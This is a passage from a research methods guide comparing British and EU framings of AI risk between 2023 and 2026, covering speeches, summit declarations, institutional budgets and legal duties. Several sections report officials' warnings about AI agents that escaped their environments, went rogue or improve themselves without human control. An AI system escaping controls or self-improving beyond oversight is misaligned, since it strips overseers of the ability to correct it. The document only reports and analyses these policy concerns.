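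They differed more in the rest of what they said about AI. Sunak warned that AI could make it "easier to build chemical or biological weapons" and that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity "could lose control of AI completely". He used these dangers to justify the new AI Safety Institute, so he gets a strong grade for both misuse and loss of control. A government analysis from the same week also warned that AI could help terrorists with propaganda, weapons and attack planning. Sunak mentioned bias and misinformation only among the risks the institute would study, so his grade for rights is weak. His grade for competitiveness is strong, because he promised "not to rush to regulate" for the sake of innovation and announced more spending on computing power.

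Von der Leyen described how EU laws on online platforms protect people's rights, then said the same should be true for AI. Her priority was that AI should develop in a "human-centric, transparent and responsible" way, and she offered the AI Act as a model for the world, so her grade for rights is strong. Her grade for competitiveness is also strong, because she promised to open Europe's supercomputers to AI start-ups. She noted that AI has military as well as civilian uses but didn't describe anyone using it for an attack, so her grade for misuse is none. Neither leader presented dependence on foreign AI as a danger.

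Von der Leyen gets a grade of weak for loss of control because her sentence about extinction doesn't specify how AI might cause it and, unlike Sunak, she did not go on to describe people losing control. But she also proposed a global panel of experts on AI, similar to the one on climate change. Another coder could reasonably treat this as a policy tied to the danger and grade her strong.

### 2025

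The entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for the British government, which published it in January 2025. The European Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan in April. Documents this long mention almost every danger somewhere, so the coding records only their main purposes.

Economic growth comes first in both the British and EU plans. Clifford recommended a twentyfold increase by 2030 in the public computing power available for AI research, special zones for data centres, and a new state unit to support British AI companies. The Commission wanted Europe to have up to five very large computing centres, which it calls gigafactories, and to at least triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years.

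Dependence on foreign technology is also a main concern in both plans, though neither leader had raised it in 2023. Clifford called for "homegrown AI", and the Commission warned about Europe's reliance on computing infrastructure controlled by non-European companies.

None of the other three frames is a main purpose of either plan. Clifford valued regulation and testing largely because they would make people more willing to use AI. The Commission's section on the AI Act is mostly about making it easier for companies to comply.

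Speeches from the same year had similar priorities. Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, launched the British plan by promising that "Britain will be one of the great AI superpowers" (*PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025)). In September, von der Leyen began her *State of the Union 2025 Address* (2025) with the words "Europe is in a fight". She spoke of Europe's ability to determine its own destiny and later called for a European AI.

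Published quotations of that call differ. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *New Europe must emerge* (2025) quotes her as calling European AI "crucial for our independence", while the news site Tech Policy Press has "essential". The difference does not affect a grade, but it could affect a word count, so researchers should use the official transcript.

### Autumn 2026

The British texts for autumn 2026 are a speech by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and a statement by the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. Narayan (2026) gave his speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, on 12 October. The coding covers the opening, in which he gave his reasons for acting. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution. He said Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills and factories, but these achieved little because nobody could enforce them, so in 1833 it created a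 factory inspectorate. He wanted "machines that leave us, human beings, in charge". He also cited the government's ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, which earns the speech a strong grade for rights.

Burnham spoke to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his warning that AI was advancing towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human control. He proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, with four guardrails:

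- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can trust that AI is a force for good, and it stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Burnham's grade for loss of control is clearly strong. So is his grade for misuse, because he ordered a review of the government's cyber defences after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that AI tools had probably made possible. Both men's grades for growth are weak, because they mention it only in passing. A more generous coder might grade Burnham strong on growth, because he announced a cabinet committee that would "unlock the opportunities" of AI as well as manage its risks. Neither text mentions dependence on foreign technology.

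For the EU, the coding uses published extracts from von der Leyen's address of 16 September and remarks that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier made five days earlier. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*, report that she warned of hacking "on a level we never thought possible", of agents that had escaped their environments, and of models that improve themselves. She wanted to discuss the pace of development with the leading American laboratories and to work with other countries on evaluating models. These passages count as strong for misuse and loss of control. She also announced a law to protect children online that would cover AI companions, which counts as strong for rights.

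She argued that Europe could draw "the greatest value" from AI without developing the most advanced models itself. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a summary of the speech, lists new projects for industrial AI in health, transport, farming, manufacturing, defence and space. Competitiveness therefore gets a strong grade. Dependence gets a weak one because she mentioned gigafactories and "tech sovereignty" mainly as areas where the EU had already made progress.

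Regnier was blunter about the companies, saying it was "high time" for them "to get their house in order" and get their advanced models under control (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He also said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases.

By autumn 2026, then, both sides were warning about loss of control. Their remedies were less alike:

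| Speaker | Danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Regnier, 11 September | Companies do not have their models under control | Enforce the AI Act |
| Von der Leyen, 16 September | Agents escape and models improve themselves | Discuss a slower pace with the laboratories; evaluate models with other countries |
| Virkkunen, 9 October | Agents go rogue | Use the existing EU rules |
| Narayan, 12 October | People are no longer in charge of machines | Build expertise in government; legislate "wherever necessary" |
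| Burnham, 30 November | AI builds itself without human control | Agree on four international guardrails |

Narayan and Virkkunen spoke three days apart, the closest of any pair. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports Virkkunen's view that the rules the EU adopted two years earlier were adequate to deal with rogue agents. Narayan, whose government had no such law, said it would use every power it had and legislate if necessary.

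Burnham and von der Leyen are further apart in time, with Burnham speaking eleven weeks later. In between, the British government suffered the attack on its benefits department, and the AI Security Institute privately briefed it on growing risks. Burnham asked the institute to publish that briefing. His stronger language may partly be a result of speaking later.

Some of the similarity between the two leaders also comes from the companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, traces the phrase "pace the frontier" to an essay that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published on 12 September. Von der Leyen used it four days later and told the European Parliament that the heads of the most advanced companies wanted to slow down on self-improving models. Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before he warned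 about such models. In 2023, Sunak and von der Leyen also quoted the same statement by AI experts. Britain and the EU can therefore sound alike because they listen to the same people, without either influencing the other.

Von der Leyen also named Canada and the United Kingdom as partners for work on model evaluation, verification and early warning, a pledge that Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) also reports. This was only a promise of cooperation, but it suggests that the Commission saw British views on testing as close to its own.

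### Which frames moved

The British grade comes first in each cell. For the plans of 2025, "minor" means that the frame is not a main purpose.

| Frame | Autumn 2023 | 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Strong, weak | Minor, minor | Strong, strong |
| Misuse and national security | Strong, none | Minor, minor | Strong, strong |
| Harm to rights and consumers | Weak, strong | Minor, minor | Strong, strong |
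| Economic competitiveness | Strong, strong | Strong, strong | Weak, strong |
| Dependence on foreign technology | None, none | Strong, strong | None, weak |

Between autumn 2023 and autumn 2026, Britain and the EU moved closer on three frames. The biggest change was on misuse, where the EU's emphasis went from none to strong. The EU also caught up with Britain on loss of control, and Britain caught up with the EU on rights. They moved slightly apart on competitiveness, which became less prominent in the British texts, and on dependence, which only the EU mentioned in 2026.

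The 2025 column shows Britain and the EU moving together. Both took up dependence between 2023 and 2025, and both had made loss of control a main concern by autumn 2026. Comparing only the first and last columns would miss almost all of the rise and fall of dependence. But the middle column is based on plans and the other two mostly on speeches, so some of these changes may come from that difference.

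The five frames also leave out jobs. Sunak and Narayan both talked about people's worries over work, and von der Leyen (2026), in *State of the Union 2026 Address*, spoke of technology's effect on "our jobs, our livelihoods and our society". A sixth frame for jobs would probably have recorded another shared concern.

### Changing one choice

Each row after the first changes one decision and leaves the rest of the coding as it was.

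| Choice | Loss of control | Misuse | Rights | Competitiveness | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original coding | Closer | Closer | Closer | Apart | Apart |
| Start in 2025 instead of 2023 | Together | Together | Together | Apart | Apart |
| Grade von der Leyen strong on loss of control in 2023 | No change | Closer | Closer | Apart | Apart |
| Use only Regnier's remarks for the EU in 2026 | Closer | No change | Apart | Apart | No change |

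Changing the start date has the largest effect on the result. Someone who measured from 2023 could report that British and EU framings had converged on most subjects. Between 2025 and 2026, however, no frame moved closer, because the two plans already had the same priorities.

The result for loss of control, probably the frame of most interest after the summer's incidents, depends on one debatable grade. If von der Leyen's quotation about extinction counts as strong, both sides already had the highest grade in 2023. This is partly a fault of the scale, which can't show any increase beyond strong. Von der Leyen said far more about agents and self-improving models in 2026 than she had about any loss of control in 2023. Measuring the share of passages about loss of control would record that increase.

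Changing the EU speaker also changes the result. Regnier was answering a question about the incidents at AI companies, so the remarks that Cornelißen quotes do not cover hackers, children or European industry. His job was to explain what the Commission could do under the law, whereas von der Leyen was presenting a programme for the year. A researcher who used his answer as the EU text would make the EU's view of AI's dangers seem much narrower than it is.

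Britain and the EU move apart on competitiveness in all four rows, but this result depends on which British texts are used for 2026. All four rows use the same two, and both are about safety. A few months earlier, the *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026* (2026) had announced a strategy to develop "sovereign compute capability" and support for British start-ups that build AI chips. If that speech were the British text, Britain would be strong on both competitiveness and dependence. The gap on competitiveness would be zero, as in 2023, and Britain would be ahead of the EU on dependence instead of behind it.

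Liz Kendall, the technology secretary in the spring of 2026, was also concerned about dependence. In April, she spoke to a defence think tank about technology as a part of national security (Kendall, 2026, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*). Government Technology's *Tech secretary calls for greater control over AI to protect national security* reports her argument that countries which fail to master AI risk losing control over their security and economic future. At London Tech Week, she said that five companies controlled 70 percent of the world's computing power for AI, and that she wanted Britain to have "greater sovereign control" over the technology (*Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*).

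Kendall and Burnham both called for control, but she was worried about which countries and companies own AI, while he was worried about whether anyone can stop it. Someone who only counted uses of the word "control" would miss this difference and wrongly conclude that British alarm about runaway systems began in the spring, before the summer's incidents.

A speaker's framing can change with the audience. In *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum*, given to the founders of AI companies in February 2026, Narayan (2026) opened with the Great Exhibition of 1851, where visitors from around the world saw the first mass-produced consumer goods. In October, in a speech about safety, he opened with child labour and factory inspectors. He drew on the same period of British history both times, first for the achievements of industry and then for its victims. The summer's incidents may have changed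 his mind, or he may have chosen each example to suit his audience.

Sunak's ministers differed in the same way. Shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, the security minister, Tugendhat, gave a speech, *Fraud and AI*, on criminals' use of the technology. The technology secretary, Donelan, said in *Science and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan's speech at Guildhall* that she wanted Britain to be "pro-innovation, pro-business, and pro-safety", and argued that making the most advanced 0.1 percent of AI safer would also benefit the other 99.9 percent. A study would make Britain look preoccupied with misuse if its only source for 2023 were Tugendhat's speech, and more interested in business if it were Donelan's.

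Using a different type of document has a similar effect for the EU. The Commission issued a long report with the 2026 address, and the report's introduction lists AI with electric vehicles, clean technology and biotechnology as an industry in which Europe can lead (European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026)). A coder who used that introduction as the EU text would grade it strong on competitiveness and none on loss of control. Britain and the EU would then appear to have moved further apart on loss of control since 2023, even though von der Leyen called for a slower pace that same autumn.

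### Summit declarations

The coding leaves out joint statements that governments sign at international summits, because the words are the same for every signatory. Whether a government signed is a separate yes-or-no indicator.

| Summit | Britain | EU | Main subject of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Risks from the most advanced models |
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
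| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Access to AI and its benefits |

Taken at face value, the signatures show Britain and the EU agreeing in 2023, disagreeing in 2025, and agreeing again in 2026. But the coding of their plans shows that their priorities were almost identical in 2025.

Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement because, a government spokesperson said, it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Britain objected to what the text left out but agreed with much of the rest. It signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, and days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The refusal suggests that Britain cared more about security than the drafters did, but it is weak evidence that Britain and the EU disagreed about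 the subjects the statement covered.

The United States also refused to sign in Paris, but Vice-President JD Vance used his speech there mainly to warn against excessive regulation. Recording only whether each country signed would suggest that Britain and the United States shared a framing, even though their stated objections were different.

Signatures are weaker evidence than refusals with stated reasons. Signing shows that a government was willing to be publicly associated with a text on that date. It does not show how important the government thinks each risk is, or that it will act on any of them, since none of the three declarations is legally binding. China and the EU both signed all three, and few people would conclude from this that they see the dangers of AI in the same way.

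The texts also differ from one summit to the next. The Bletchley declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models, and 28 countries and the EU signed it. More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which focused much more on sharing the benefits of AI. Many governments can accept a broad statement more easily, so the growing number of signatures does not show that more of them agree about catastrophic risks.

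Burnham's Manchester Compact could be a better test. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and the EU is a member in its own right. If both accept a text that commits them to keeping AI under human control and letting independent experts check developers, they will have agreed on a remedy as well as a danger. Drafts would be even more useful because they would show what wording each side asked for and where it gave way.

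### Disagreement inside each side

On 11 September 2026, more than 70 British MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking for a ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. They wanted Burnham to support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would prohibit developing or operating such systems in Britain, and to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. They called superintelligence a "national and international security threat". The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

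Narayan opposed a new law at the Labour Party conference, arguing that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence because the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model. He did not want "a bill for the sake of doing a bill", Breese reports. A lawyer she consulted thought he had overstated the law, since developers can train models on licensed material and copyright infringement generally leads to a civil claim rather than a criminal charge.

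By the end of November, Burnham described the danger much as the parliamentarians did. Both feared that people would lose control of systems more capable than themselves, and both wanted an international agreement. But the parliamentarians wanted to forbid the technology, while Burnham wanted guardrails for it. On the remedy, he was closer to von der Leyen, who wanted to slow development and test models with other countries, than to the 70 members of his own Parliament.

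Disagreement within the EU went beyond the difference between von der Leyen's call for a slower pace and her officials' confidence in the AI Act. In her 2026 address, she called the Act "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place" and said that the Commission's 12 proposals to simplify EU law were saving businesses about €17 billion a year in administrative costs. One of those proposals postponed parts of the Act. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, told Soares and Jahangir that she was praising guardrails while the Commission worked with the technology industry to deregulate.

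Others thought the speech didn't go far enough on advanced AI. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found von der Leyen "unusually direct" about the risks but wanted clear red lines and a credible plan for what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system would stay under human control. Cori Crider, who runs the Future of Tech Institute, objected to the framing, which she thought von der Leyen had copied "almost wholesale" from Amodei.

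## Comparing institutional mandates, budgets and staff

When a government sets up a body to deal with AI, the written mandate names risks and tasks, which correspond to the problem and the remedy in a frame. Ministers can call several dangers urgent in one speech, but they have to divide a limited budget among them, so spending and staffing show which tasks the government puts first. Causes and moral judgements appear mostly in speeches and recitals, so institutional evidence covers only about half of a frame.

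The factory inspectorate that Narayan cited as a precedent in October 2026 began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. That headcount suggests that Parliament took child labour much less seriously than the factory laws alone would indicate.

Spending can indicate a government's priorities, because money is scarce and the government has to choose what to fund. But spending also depends on how much it costs to address each danger and on the remedy chosen. A biology laboratory costs more than a team that checks hiring software for bias, even if ministers fear both dangers equally. A government that tests models itself pays for engineers and computers, whereas one that obliges companies to do the testing pays mainly for officials to check the results. Britain has relied on the first approach and the EU on the second, so the EU might spend less even if it were just as worried. Comparing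 how each government divides its money, and how that division changes, is therefore safer than comparing totals.

### Collecting, coding and matching

Researchers start with each institution's founding text and add every later change to the institution's name, tasks or place in government. They should date each document, because official sources can conflict. GOV.UK lists the AI Security Institute (AISI) as part of the Cabinet Office. On the institute's website, the footer below de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), but the footer is probably out of date.

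The next step is to code separately the tasks an institution must carry out, the powers it has, and the risks named in its mandate. A minister may list a risk at a launch without assigning anyone to deal with it, and separate columns for tasks and risks make such cases visible.

Researchers then match each budget line and each group of staff to the coded tasks. They should note the currency, the year and the number of years the money covers. Many lines serve more than one frame, so the result is usually a range:

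lowest share of frame k = money for k alone / total

highest share of frame k = all money that serves k, alone or with other frames / total

Comparing budget shares avoids converting pounds into euros. But if each government's share is known only as a range, the gap between them is also a range. Suppose loss of control received between 8 and 32 percent of the money in Britain and between 20 and 40 percent in the EU. The gap could then be anything from 0 to 32 percentage points, so these figures could not support a claim that it had narrowed from 15 points to 10.

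### AISI from 2023 to 2026

The British government published AISI's founding document on 2 November 2023. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute overview* (2023) states that the institute's mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" when AI advances quickly or unexpectedly. That mission names no particular danger, so a coder has to look at the rest of the document and the launch announcements, which covered risks ranging from bias to loss of control. Government Business' *UK launches AI Safety Institute* adds that the institute would test models before and after release.

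The institute took over only part of the work of its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the institute took on safety research and evaluations. DSIT kept the taskforce's other two jobs: finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, he moved the emphasis away from bias and misinformation and towards cyberattacks, fraud and biological weapons developed with AI. The institute also started a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The team is better evidence of a changed framing than the new name, because it changes what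 staff work on.

| | November 2023 | February 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Minimise surprise from advances in AI | Greater focus on national security | Give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" |
| Risks named | Cyber-attacks, chemical weapons, bias, misinformation, loss of control | Cyberattacks, fraud, biological weapons, child exploitation | Loss of control, serious incidents with AI agents |
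| Tasks | Test models, do safety research | Investigate criminal uses of AI with the Home Office | Test new models, develop and test mitigations, plan for agent incidents, draft technical standards |

The tasks for late 2026 come from the AI Security Institute's (AISI) current description of itself and from the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). According to that announcement, AISI is working with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on agents because a major incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. The Prime Minister has since given AISI a diplomatic task too. The Prime Minister's Office says the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and that other countries may use its expertise.

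In 2025, the institute reduced its emphasis on bias and misinformation more than it increased its emphasis on security. Its founding document had already discussed cyber-attacks and chemical weapons. A coder who looked only at the institute's name would record a turn towards security and miss the larger change.

This conflicts with the evidence from speeches, in which Britain gave more weight to rights and consumer harms in autumn 2026 than in autumn 2023. One explanation is that work on these harms moved outside AISI. Narayan's main example in October was the ban on AI-made intimate images, which does not depend on AISI, and he said he and another cabinet minister, Lisa Nandy, were dealing with new social harms. AISI's remit is therefore not a sufficient measure of the British government's whole view of AI risk.

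### The AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, before the AI Act became law. The decision placed the office in the Commission's digital policy department and gave it two jobs. The first was to prepare for and enforce the Act, which included developing ways to evaluate general-purpose models, watching for unforeseen risks and investigating possible breaches. The second was to promote AI, for example by supporting start-ups and uses that would help the European economy.

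The EU's AI Office had five units when it took shape in May 2024. The AI safety unit dealt with the systemic risks of the most capable models, and another with regulation and compliance. The other three covered research excellence and robotics, innovation and policy coordination, and AI for the good of society. Britain had separated safety work from promotion six months earlier, when DSIT kept the taskforce's promotional work. Comparing the whole AI Office with AISI would therefore count EU officials who promote AI but leave out their British counterparts.

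The AI Act turned the first kind of work into a legal duty. Since August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. AISI has no comparable powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill.

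The Commission named the systemic risks again when it presented its enforcement team on 31 July 2026. *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation of people, threats to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The list is close to that in recital 110, so the EU's mandate had changed little since 2024.

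The mandates of AISI and the AI Office now both cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They seem to have diverged on rights and manipulation, because the EU kept both subjects while AISI reduced its work on bias and misinformation. The mandates thus suggest slight divergence on rights, whereas the speeches suggested convergence. The evidence is thin because it rests on a secondary account of the 2025 change, and because AISI's current mission is broad enough to cover almost any risk from advanced AI. It would be stronger if AISI also published less research on bias after 2025.

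### Money and posts by year

The table below gives the main figures and what each one counts.

| Date | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million for the Frontier AI Taskforce, including work that DSIT later kept | The AI Office did not yet exist |
| January 2024 | 168 combined years of frontier AI experience at AISI, up from 150 in November | |
| May 2024 | | More than 140 staff planned for the whole AI Office |
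| Last Spending Review before the 2026 Budget | £200 million, which the government groups with testing, cyber defence and public services | |
| July 2026 | | 36 staff in the evaluation unit, according to news reports |
| October 2026 | A further £120 million for AISI; "over a hundred" technical experts | |

The EU column has no budget figures. The AI Office has no separate legal identity, so its costs are part of the Commission's budget. A researcher could estimate them by multiplying the number of staff at each grade by the average cost of that grade, then adding the value of contracts for research and model testing.

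It is also hard to tell from the British figures how spending on AI safety changed. UKAuthority's *UK Government plans to set up AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes the £100 million taskforce as initially focused on public services. Treating all of that money as AISI's first budget would overstate British spending on safety in 2023 and so understate any later increase. The £100 million also cannot be compared with the £120 million of 2026 as if both were annual budgets, because the £120 million is an addition to whatever AISI already had.

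The table gives figures for two dates for only one measure, the combined years of frontier AI experience on the AI Safety Institute's team. In early 2024 the institute called this its core performance indicator and reported a rise from 150 to 168 in about two months. Unlike a headcount, the measure gives some indication of expertise. But the 18 extra years could come from hiring one veteran or nine people with two years each, and the total would also rise if nobody joined and the existing staff stayed another year.

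The figure of 36 staff needs care because two articles apply it to different groups. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, applied it to the evaluation unit. In September, AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech website, applied it to the EU-wide team enforcing the Act. The two articles may rely on the same source, so the second adds little confirmation. AI Founders also reports that eight think tanks, with dozens of experts, asked the Commission to increase the number to 160 by 2030. Because this is a request, the 160 should not go into a table of planned posts.

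The two staff figures count different things. Narayan counted technical experts across the whole of AISI, while the EU figure of 36 covers all the staff of one unit and may include lawyers and assistants. AISI's figure is almost three times the EU unit's, but if a third of the unit's staff were not technical, the ratio of technical staff would be more than four to one. If whole organisations were compared, the AI Office, with its planned 140 posts, might be larger than AISI. The figures support the narrower claim that Britain had more technical specialists on frontier AI in one place than the EU did in 2026. Showing convergence or divergence would require the same count for an earlier year.

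### Dividing the £500 million

The Prime Minister's Office said in November 2026 that the Budget had added £500 million for tests of frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. How much of this counts as spending on frontier AI safety depends on what each item is for, though a headline could easily describe the whole sum that way.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four items under security:

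- £120 million for AISI
- £165 million for biosecurity
- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to defend computer systems
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, known as the NERV Centre

*Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) adds £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. It also adds £24 million for cyber security in public services.

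These six items add up to £479 million, close to the official total of £500 million. Without biosecurity, the other five come to only £314 million, so the government probably included it, even though its description of the total does not mention it. The table starts with the narrowest definition of frontier risk and adds one group of items at a time.

| What counts as spending on frontier risk | Amount | Share of £500 million |
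|---|---|---|
| AISI | £120 million | 24% |
| The above and the National Agentic Security Unit | £160 million | 32% |
| The above and biosecurity | £325 million | 65% |
| The above, the Cyber Shield and the NERV Centre | £455 million | 91% |
| The above and cyber security in public services | £479 million | 96% |

The share can therefore range from 24 to 96 percent. If biosecurity was not part of the £500 million, the widest definition gives 63 percent and leaves £186 million unexplained.

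The second row is the most defensible for a study of frontier risk, because AISI tests the most capable models and the new unit deals with agents that escape control. The other items are partly responses to advanced AI, but they would be useful without it. Better disease surveillance also helps against natural outbreaks, and stronger hospital cyber security also protects against criminals who do not use AI. A study of how Britain prepares for all the consequences of AI could reasonably use a wider definition, provided that it applies the same definition to the EU and so counts European spending on hospital cyber security and disease surveillance.

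Sorting the same money by frame gives a clearer result. The agentic security unit falls under loss of control, while biosecurity and cyber defence, £319 million in all, fall under misuse and national security. AISI works on both frames. Using the formulas above, loss of control received between 8 and 32 percent of the £500 million, and misuse between 64 and 88 percent. Misuse therefore received more money however one divides AISI's budget.

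That conclusion fails if biosecurity was not included. Of the remaining £314 million, loss of control received between 13 and 51 percent and misuse between 49 and 87 percent, so either could have received more. Knowing how AISI divides its staff between the two would narrow both ranges considerably.

Someone who read only the Budget would probably describe Britain as more worried about attackers than about loss of control, yet Burnham's warnings in November gave most prominence to AI that builds itself without human control. The difference does not prove that he was insincere, because a government can readily buy better cyber defences, whereas nobody knows how to buy protection against runaway AI.

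In the speeches coded for autumn 2026, Britain did not mention dependence on foreign technology, but HM Treasury presented part of its wider October AI package as a way to reduce it. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, lists £60 million more for a fund that invests in British AI companies, £60 million for a scheme to procure research and development, and £18 million for a chip design academy. This £138 million is more than the new money for AISI. The British government was still concerned about dependence on foreign technology that autumn, although it left the subject out of its speeches about safety.

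### Faults in the method, and what can be done about them

AISI is a research body and the AI Office is a supervisor, so they need different staff. AISI needs engineers who can test models. The AI Office needs some of these too, but also lawyers who can build a case that survives a challenge in court. It may need fewer testers because it can order a company to hand over documents. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists Britain's lack of a similar power over access to models among the gaps in the British approach. Researchers can partly correct for the difference in staff by comparing only people who do the same job, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities. The difference is also worth recording because it shows that the two sides have chosen different remedies.

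Announced funding can differ from actual spending because projects start late and ministers sometimes announce the same sum twice. In its description of AISI's £120 million, the Treasury does not say how many years the money covers, although it gives periods for other items in the package, such as £23 million over three years for a new AI Economics Institute. If the £120 million covers one year, it is a very large increase, but over four years it is £30 million a year. Annual accounts settle such questions, and DSIT has published its accounts for 2025–26, but money from the October 2026 Budget will not appear in accounts until 2027 at the earliest. Announcements are still useful because they show what ministers want the public to think they are paying for, which is part of a framing. A comparison should therefore include them, in a separate column from actual spending.

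Company contributions can also inflate the totals. The new biosecurity laboratory will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Adding the two could triple the apparent public spending. The credits cost the companies much less than their list price if the companies have spare computing power, and they are not evidence of how the government ranks the danger.

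Pay and hiring rules make headcounts a less reliable measure of a government's priorities. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing excellent technical people into government although it pays less than the private sector. Another institution with the same budget and priorities might have many empty posts because its salaries are too low or its recruitment is too slow. Counting only filled posts would then understate how important the danger is to that government. The best remedy is to record both approved and filled posts. Approved posts reflect a government's priorities more closely, and vacancies show how far it has managed to carry them out.

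Perhaps the hardest problem is counting the work that other parts of government do. In Britain, the NCSC, the Home Office and the new agentic security unit all work on risks from advanced AI, so AISI's staff are only part of the total. In the EU, national authorities do much of the work on high-risk AI products, and by March 2026 only eight member states had reportedly told the Commission which body would be their contact point. Member states also remain responsible for national security, so the French or German equivalents of the NCSC would not appear in the Commission's figures.

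Researchers can compare staff numbers by choosing a task and counting everyone who performs it, whichever organisation employs them. This is manageable for frontier model testing, where the count would cover AISI and a few partners in Britain, and the AI Office's evaluation unit and any national institutes in the EU. For cyber defence, it would require figures from 27 governments, and some of those figures are secret. The available figures can support little more than a narrow count of the two central institutions and a wider count of one well-defined task, reported separately.

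## Comparing obligations written into law

Mandates and budgets cover what governments do themselves. Their requirements for AI companies are mostly in legislation, which usually states a frame's remedy more precisely than a speech does. But comparing whole laws would show only that the EU has an AI Act, with 113 articles, and Britain has no equivalent.

### Breaking a law into duties

A more useful approach is to split each jurisdiction's law into single duties and record five things about each one: who owes it, what triggers it, what they must do, what the penalty is, and when the duty takes effect. One article may contain several duties. Article 55 of the AI Act, for example, has four for companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. A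 model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

The table below records the duty to report incidents. The British column describes the clause the government tabled in October 2026 for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, based on Smith and Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

| Field | EU: AI Act, Article 55 | Britain: proposed clause |
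|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | Companies that put a model with systemic risk on the EU market | Possibly developers whose models energy companies or data centres use |
| Trigger | A serious incident, such as a death or major disruption of critical infrastructure | An AI cyber security incident; details to follow |
| What they must do | Report to the AI Office "without undue delay" | Details to follow in secondary legislation |
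| Penalty | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Sanctions; details to follow |
| Date | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | None yet |

Secondary legislation means detailed rules that ministers make under an Act of Parliament. Most of the British column depends on it, so the clause is closer to a power to create a duty than to a duty itself.

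Each duty then gets three separate scores. *Presence* is 1 if there is any arrangement for the purpose, even a voluntary one, and 0 if there is none. *Bindingness* runs from 0 to 3:

- 0: nothing
- 1: voluntary cooperation, or a general law that covers only part of the matter
- 2: a specific rule that does not apply yet, or one whose details are in a code that companies may decline to sign
- 3: a specific rule that officials can enforce now

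*Scope* is 1 if the arrangement covers one sector or a few developers, 2 if it covers most frontier developers, and 3 if it covers all those that sell in the jurisdiction.

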